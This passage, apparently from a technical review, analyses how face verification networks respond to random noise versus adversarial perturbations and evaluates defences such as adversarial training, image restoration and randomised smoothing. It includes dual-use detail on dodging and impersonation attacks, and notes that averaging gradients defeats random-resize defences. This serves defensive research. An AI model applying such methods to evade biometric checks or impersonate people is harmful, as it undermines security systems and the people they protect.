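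Several differences between the studies limit the precision of these ratios:

- Yang and colleagues altered one image per pair. Kang and colleagues applied the corruptions to the whole of LFW, so both images were probably noisy.
- The attacks used thresholds set on clean images. If the noise benchmark refitted its thresholds, the ratios are too high.
- Some networks resize the image before processing it, which can weaken the noise.
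- The attack results are medians for individual pairs, while the noise results are averages over five severities.

These differences could change a ratio considerably, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 30 or more on every network. Measurements with a fixed threshold support this. When Sarıtaş and Ekenel added Gaussian noise to LFW, their ArcFace-trained network lost almost no accuracy up to σ = 32, even when only one image per pair was noisy. Their mildest noise, at σ = 2, was about 2.5 times the size of the optimised perturbation that makes the public ArcFace network reject half of the genuine pairs, and it would still have been slightly larger if resizing had halved it. Because the two networks differ, this is only an approximate control for perturbation size.

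### Recent attacks and the missing control

More recent work has concentrated on attacks that succeed without access to the target network or in front of a real camera. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes several. AdvFaces trains a second network to produce the perturbations, mainly around the eyes, nose and mouth. Once trained, it no longer needs the network it was trained against. The survey reports a 97.22% success rate for dodging. Diverse Parameters Augmentation computes the attack on many versions of a substitute network, saved at different points in its training, so that the attack transfers better to the target network. ProjAttacker projects a changing pattern of light onto a person's face.

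The survey compares attacks by the access they require, the measure of similarity they use and their aim. It does not report the effect of a random change of the same size for any of them. It also calls adversarial perturbations "imperceptible noises", which can mislead readers because an attacker computes these perturbations deliberately.

A suitable control would depend on the attack. Gaussian noise over the whole image would be a poor match for AdvFaces, since part of that attack's effect may come from where it places the changes. Randomising the signs of those changes while keeping them around the eyes, nose and mouth would separate the effect of location from that of optimisation. For ProjAttacker, researchers could project random patterns with the same brightness and contrast onto the same faces. Without such a control, a high success rate shows that the attack works but not how much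 of its effect depends on the computed pattern.

Image classification offers a closer comparison, though it involves objects instead of faces. For most images in the CIFAR-10 tests by Ford and colleagues, noise that caused a 1% error rate was about 24 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack could find that caused an error.

That experiment used the same images and networks for both perturbations, but the noise was 24 times as large as the attack. If the noise were scaled down to the attack's size, the linear formula would predict almost no errors, because the nearest boundary would be 55 standard deviations away. The ratios from the face studies are for larger images and a much higher error rate, so they do not directly confirm the factor of 24.

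### Different kinds of error

Noise and attacks also cause different mistakes. Noise tends to lower similarity much more for genuine pairs than for impostor pairs, whose similarity is already low. A traveller with a noisy live photograph is therefore more likely to be turned away than to pass as someone else.

Random noise is very unlikely to make a face match a particular other person. If noise sent a 512-number embedding in a completely random direction, its similarity to any given clean photograph would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. ArcFace's threshold of 0.28 is more than six standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a match would be below one in a billion. VGG-Face's result on PaSC suggests that real embeddings of noisy faces are not spread evenly, but the false matches there probably occurred between two noisy images. With random noise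 on the live photograph alone, an impostor cannot steer its embedding towards that of the passport holder's clean picture.

An impersonation attack lets the attacker choose whom the network mistakes them for, because they compute the perturbation for that person's photograph. For ArcFace, the median change needed was 0.64 on the 0–255 scale, less than for dodging. The same method can hide a person from a watchlist or get them through a gate under another name.

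Someone who only wants to avoid recognition may not need an optimised perturbation, because heavy random noise can also prevent a match or keep the detector from finding a face. However, a human operator can see heavy noise. An operator can't see an adversarial perturbation of less than one brightness step, and it usually doesn't stop the detector from finding the face.

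## Whether protection against one kind of noise protects against the other

If random noise and adversarial perturbations cause errors through the same weakness, a defence against one should also help against the other. Among ordinarily trained face networks, dodging attacks tend to need larger perturbations against those that tolerate noise, but this correlation can have many causes. Experiments with defences are better evidence because they deliberately change the network or its input and show which errors become rarer.

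### Training on noisy images

The simplest defence against noise is to add it to the training photographs. For small σ, this acts on average like a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixel changes. In the linear model, lower sensitivity also makes attacks harder. If training halves ‖g‖₂ without changing the clean scores, the distance D to the decision boundary doubles, so random noise and attacks would both have to be twice as strong to do the same damage.

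However, the attacker's advantage of about 194 remains. Suppose training produced a face network that erred on only 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, a higher noise level than severity 5 in the benchmark of Kang and colleagues. Under the linear formula, its nearest error would be at a distance of 1.16, or a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale, which would still be hard to see.

Noise training does help face networks against noise, as the experiment with a lensless camera showed, but that result concerns noise alone.

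Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, looked at whether the benefit carries over to adversarial attacks. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, so their results are not about faces. They measured how much each output of an early network layer varied when Gaussian noise was added to the image, and which outputs varied together. They then injected random noise with the same pattern at that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

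Without injected noise, the network had 0% accuracy under AutoPGD, an automated version of projected gradient descent, at ε = 0.16 on the 0–1 scale. With injected noise modelled on Gaussian image noise, accuracy was 69% at ε = 0.04 and 33% at ε = 0.18. Noise modelled on the attack itself gave 72% and 25% at the same strengths. Random image noise was therefore about as useful as the attack for finding the network's weak directions. Modelling the injected noise on most other image changes, such as blur and rotation, gave little or no protection against attacks.

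Some of their results fit the idea of a shared weakness less well. Injecting plain noise, equally strong and independent for every output, raised accuracy against the gradient-free Square attack from 6% to 59%. It raised accuracy against strong Gaussian image noise only from 59% to 62%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison is rough because the injected noise was stronger in the first test. Ordinary adversarial training also protected better against attacks than the patterned noise did, with 74% accuracy rather than 57% against projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1.

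The pictures in this experiment have only 784 values, so √d is 28, compared with 194 for a face image. An attacker has far more directions to exploit in a face image, so noise training may protect less there.

To improve recognition of poor-quality faces, *DArFace* (Gulshad and Aldahlawi, 2025) trains on other kinds of damage. It rotates, shifts, scales and locally warps the training photographs, searching for the settings that increase the network's loss most. This is a form of adversarial training, but the search covers a handful of geometric settings instead of tens of thousands of pixel values. An additional loss term encourages similar embeddings for differently deformed images.

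On TinyFace, where the average image measures 20 × 16 pixels, rank-1 accuracy rose from 63.22% for an ArcFace network to 68.24% for Gulshad and Aldahlawi's network, whose training includes a search for deformations. AdaFace, which involves no such search, reached 68.21%. They also trained on cropped, low-resolution and recoloured images, so the deformations may not account for the whole gain over ArcFace. On IJB-B, a set of mixed-quality photographs and video frames, the share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 43.15% to 48.08% at the strictest threshold but fell slightly at two looser ones. The images in these sets are poor for many reasons, so the gains can't be credited to better tolerance of noise.

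### Adversarially trained face networks under noise

Adversarial training solves two problems in alternation. For each training photograph, it looks for the perturbation η that most increases the loss L, and it then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

min_θ average of [ max L(f(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where y is the correct person. Yang and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 scale and searched with nine steps of projected gradient descent. They call this version PGD-AT. They also used TRADES, which trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed version.

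Kang and colleagues later ran seven adversarially trained networks on LFW-C. Five of them are probably the same networks as in the earlier study, since each has a counterpart there with a clean accuracy within 0.7 points. The table lists their accuracy under noise and the median size of the smallest perturbation that achieves dodging, on the 0–255 scale. The L2 values come from the Carlini–Wagner attack and the L∞ values from the basic iterative method.

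| Training loss and defence | Clean | Gaussian | Poisson | L2 (root mean square) | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, none | 99.53% | 81.77% | 78.61% | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Softmax, PGD-AT | 90.85% | 71.37% | 68.23% | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| Softmax, TRADES | 90.65% | 79.05% | 76.34% | 2.38 | 10.59 |
| AM-Softmax, none | 99.18% | 89.23% | 87.21% | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| AM-Softmax, PGD-AT | 84.57% | 70.63% | 67.86% | 2.00 | 9.88 |
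| CosFace, none | 99.70% | 88.70% | 86.42% | 0.85 | 1.78 |
| CosFace, PGD-AT | 85.53% | 71.01% | 68.48% | 1.96 | 9.83 |
| ArcFace, none | 99.67% | 87.05% | 84.48% | 0.81 | 1.72 |
| ArcFace, PGD-AT | 87.07% | 73.78% | 71.09% | 1.86 | 9.89 |

Adversarial training increased the smallest successful L∞ perturbation by a factor of 5.5 to 7, and the smallest successful L2 perturbation by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1. But all seven adversarially trained networks were less accurate than their undefended counterparts under both Gaussian and Poisson noise.

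Part of the deficit already existed on clean photographs, where adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. Counting only the further loss under noise is a fairer comparison, but it changes the result for only one network. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the TRADES network with the softmax loss by 11.6 points, compared with 17.8 for its undefended counterpart. The other six adversarially trained networks lost more than their undefended counterparts, even though they started closer to the 50% floor.

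Kang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings no gains under natural corruptions. But in their own results, the adversarially trained TRADES network scored slightly higher than the undefended network under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white (68.31% against 64.73%).

Under the linear model, PGD-AT should have greatly increased noise tolerance, because it moved the softmax network's nearest dodging errors 2.6 times as far away. If noise tolerance had grown by the same factor, severity 5 noise (σ = 0.38) would have affected this network as σ = 0.14 affects the undefended one. The undefended network is 97.50% accurate at σ = 0.12 and 89.98% at σ = 0.18, so the loss at severity 5 should have been less than 10 points. The actual loss, averaged over all five severities, was 19.5 points.

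One likely reason is that the training perturbations are much smaller than the benchmark noise. They change each value by at most 8, whereas the mildest benchmark noise has a σ of 20.4 and the strongest a σ of 96.9. The noisy images therefore lie far outside the region in which training made the network stable. The lower accuracy on clean images also suggests that more pairs start near the threshold, where a small fall in similarity can break a match. Differences in training photographs could explain some of the gap too, because Yang and colleagues trained the defended networks on the CASIA-WebFace collection.

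### Restoring the photograph first

An operator can clean up the image before recognition instead of changing the network. Kang and colleagues tried three restoration programs built to repair damaged face images. GFPGAN uses a generative adversarial network, CodeFormer uses a transformer, and DiffBIR uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps.

The reported changes in accuracy are in percentage points, so +8.92 means that accuracy rose by 8.92 points after restoration. The severity is not stated, but each network's change is a multiple of one pair in 6,000, which suggests a single severity rather than an average over five. At severities 1 and 2, adding the changes to the accuracies under Gaussian noise would put some restored accuracies above 100%. At severity 3, adding GFPGAN's changes gives between 95.1% and 98.7% for all 19 networks, so severity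 3 (σ = 0.18) is the most plausible setting.

| Program | Gaussian, mean of 19 networks | Poisson, mean of 19 networks | Poisson, SphereFace | Poisson, ArcFace | Poisson, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | +8.92 | +11.53 | +25.27 | +1.67 | −0.40 |
| CodeFormer | +8.18 | +10.67 | +22.60 | +1.28 | −1.35 |
| DiffBIR | +4.03 | +5.06 | +16.57 | −3.22 | −7.47 |

If the severity is right, restoring the images with GFPGAN raised SphereFace's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 71.3% to 95.1%. GFPGAN uses general information about faces but no other photograph of the person, so it can't recover identity information that the noise destroyed. The noisy images must therefore still have contained enough information to decide nearly all pairs. SphereFace failed mainly because it could not use that information in an unfamiliar kind of image.

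AdaFace was already 97.3% accurate on these Poisson images, and all three restoration programs lowered its accuracy. Kang and colleagues suggest that restoration distorts facial landmarks, and that for a robust network this harm outweighs the benefit of removing the noise.

A short calculation shows how a denoiser loses identity detail. Suppose that a pixel at some place in an aligned face has the average value m across people and varies between them with a standard deviation τ. If both this variation and the noise are normally distributed, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

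x̂ = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (x' − m).

The denoiser thus pulls every pixel towards the average face, which weakens fine features more than broad ones. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.18, it keeps only 7% of a pixel's deviation from that average, so a mole one pixel wide nearly disappears. For a feature that covers 25 pixels, averaging lowers the noise to 0.036, so the denoiser keeps 66% of the deviation.

Generative programs avoid this smooth look by adding plausible detail learned from other faces. The image is sharper, but the detail may not match the person in the photograph. Restoration can also lower accuracy when the image's problem is something other than noise. DiffBIR lowered average accuracy by 10.5 points on low-contrast images, so an operator would need to check for noise before using it.

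### Attacks that take the defence into account

These restoration results cover only corruptions. A restorer might well remove an adversarial perturbation of less than one brightness step if the attacker computed it for the face network alone. An attacker who knows about the restorer, written ρ, can attack the restorer and the face network as a single network. The score is then the similarity between f(ρ(x)) and f(r), and its gradient accounts for what the restorer removes. A test that omits this combined attack measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about the restorer.

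Whether JPEG compression helps can depend on the attack. Yang and colleagues compressed each image before their softmax network received it. With compression, the median L2 change that the basic iterative method needed for dodging rose from 0.84 to 1.36, but the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Compression didn't help against noise either, since accuracy was 80.61% with it and 81.77% without.

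Random resizing and padding gives the sharpest contrast between noise and attacks, because it leaves the face network unchanged. It slightly resizes each image and places it at a random position within a border. The defence raised the median Carlini–Wagner perturbation for dodging from 0.78 to 1.86, close to the result of adversarial training, and hardly changed clean accuracy. Accuracy under Gaussian noise was 81.34%, no better than without the defence.

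This defence appears to more than double resistance to attacks without changing noise tolerance. But its random step also makes the gradient unreliable, since a direction that works for one position may not work for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random sizes and positions at each step of the attack. If the attack tested here used only one random version at a time, one that averages could find smaller perturbations, and much of the apparent gain would disappear.

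### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness to every attack within a stated L2 distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established its present form for image classifiers. The method can also be applied to face verification.

1. The system makes many copies of the live photograph and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
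2. The face network compares every copy with the stored reference and answers "same person" or "different people".
3. The system outputs the majority answer.
4. From the votes, it calculates a value p that the true share of noisy copies with the majority answer almost certainly exceeds.

No change to the photograph with an L2 length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the majority answer.

The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that the network's predictions can't differ much between them. In the worst case, the network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and the majority class's share of the predictions falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). That share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

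Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with 1 − μ in place of p, to infer the distance to the nearest error. They applied it to the network itself, where it holds only if the decision boundary is nearly flat. For the majority vote, the formula has been proved for a boundary of any shape.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length R is 0.58. The noise added to each copy of a 112 × 112 colour image has an L2 length of about 48, more than 80 times R. An R of 0.58 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.76 on the 0–255 scale, slightly less than the median dodging perturbation of 0.79 for the undefended ArcFace network. To rule out perturbations of roughly that size, the system has to recognise faces under noise almost as strong as severity 4.

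Adding more votes increases the radius R only slowly. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If it does so for 100,000 copies, R rises to 0.95. A border gate would have to run its network 100 times as often to make the radius about one and a half times as large.

The guarantee is that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. At σ = 0.26, the undefended softmax network is only 69.82% accurate, probably because it rejects many genuine pairs. Smoothing would return some of those wrong rejections as final answers and certify them. The network therefore needs training on noisy faces first, and the better it handles them, the larger the guaranteed radius.

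Impersonation is easier to rule out than dodging because noise seldom raises an impostor pair's similarity score above the threshold, so the model labels nearly all noisy copies "different people". A radius of 0.95 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 1.25, about twice the median impersonation perturbation for ArcFace.

A system could also average the similarity scores instead of counting votes. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 gives a similar guarantee:

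R = σ·[Φ⁻¹((1 + s̄)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + T)/2)],

where s̄ is the average score over the noise and T the threshold. In the earlier invented example, a genuine pair fell from 0.70 to an average of about 0.50 at σ = 0.26, and 11% of noisy copies failed. Averaging the scores guarantees a radius of only 0.08 for this pair, whereas counting votes guarantees 0.32. The vote does better because it also uses the fact that the scores rarely stray far from their average.

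Smoothing can make a system more sensitive to camera noise. If the photograph already has noise with σ = 0.18 and the system adds noise with σ = 0.25, the network receives noise with a total σ of √(0.18² + 0.25²), or about 0.31. The defence relies on the network's tolerance of random noise to protect against attacks, so the noise it adds leaves the network less able to tolerate noise from the camera.

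### One cause or two

Randomized smoothing proves that a network that is accurate under noise can be used to build a classifier that resists small perturbations. Because the guarantee covers only the majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, it does not prove that an ordinary network's weaknesses to random noise and to adversarial perturbations have the same cause.

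The experiments of Preble and colleagues and the correlation among undefended face networks support a shared cause. The adversarially trained face networks are the strongest evidence against it, and Ford and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their classifier of handwritten digits. The two softmax networks in the table also differ in accuracy by almost 8 points under Gaussian noise, although their clean accuracy is nearly equal and their L2 perturbations are 2.06 and 2.38.

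The second-order model is consistent with both sets of results. The effects of attacks and weak noise both depend on ‖g‖₂, the sensitivity of one pair's score, so lowering it helps against both. The fall in average similarity under strong noise depends on ‖J‖²_F, which measures the sensitivity of the whole embedding.

Suppose that a 512-number embedding of unit length can move in 511 independent directions, and that an image change of a given size moves it 10 units in the direction that affects this pair's score and 1 unit in each of the others. The squares of these movements add up to 100 + 510, or 610. If a defence halves only the 10-unit movement, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large, but the sum falls to 535, so strong noise does only 12% less damage to the average score. If a defence instead halves the other 510 movements, the sum falls by 63%, to 227.5, but the attack is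 no harder.

Adversarial training concentrates on the directions an attacker would choose, which fits the first case. Weak networks recovered most of their lost accuracy once the noise was removed. This suggests that much of the loss also had a cause largely unrelated to small perturbations, which is that the noisy images were unlike those in the networks' training set.

A direct test would be to train the same face network on the same photographs in three ways: normally, with Gaussian noise, and with adversarial perturbations. Each version's accuracy would then be measured under increasingly strong noise and attacks, with the match threshold fixed on clean images. If the Gaussian and adversarial perturbations used in training had equal L2 length, the results would show whether adversarial training fails under noise because of the directions its perturbations cover or because they are so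 small.
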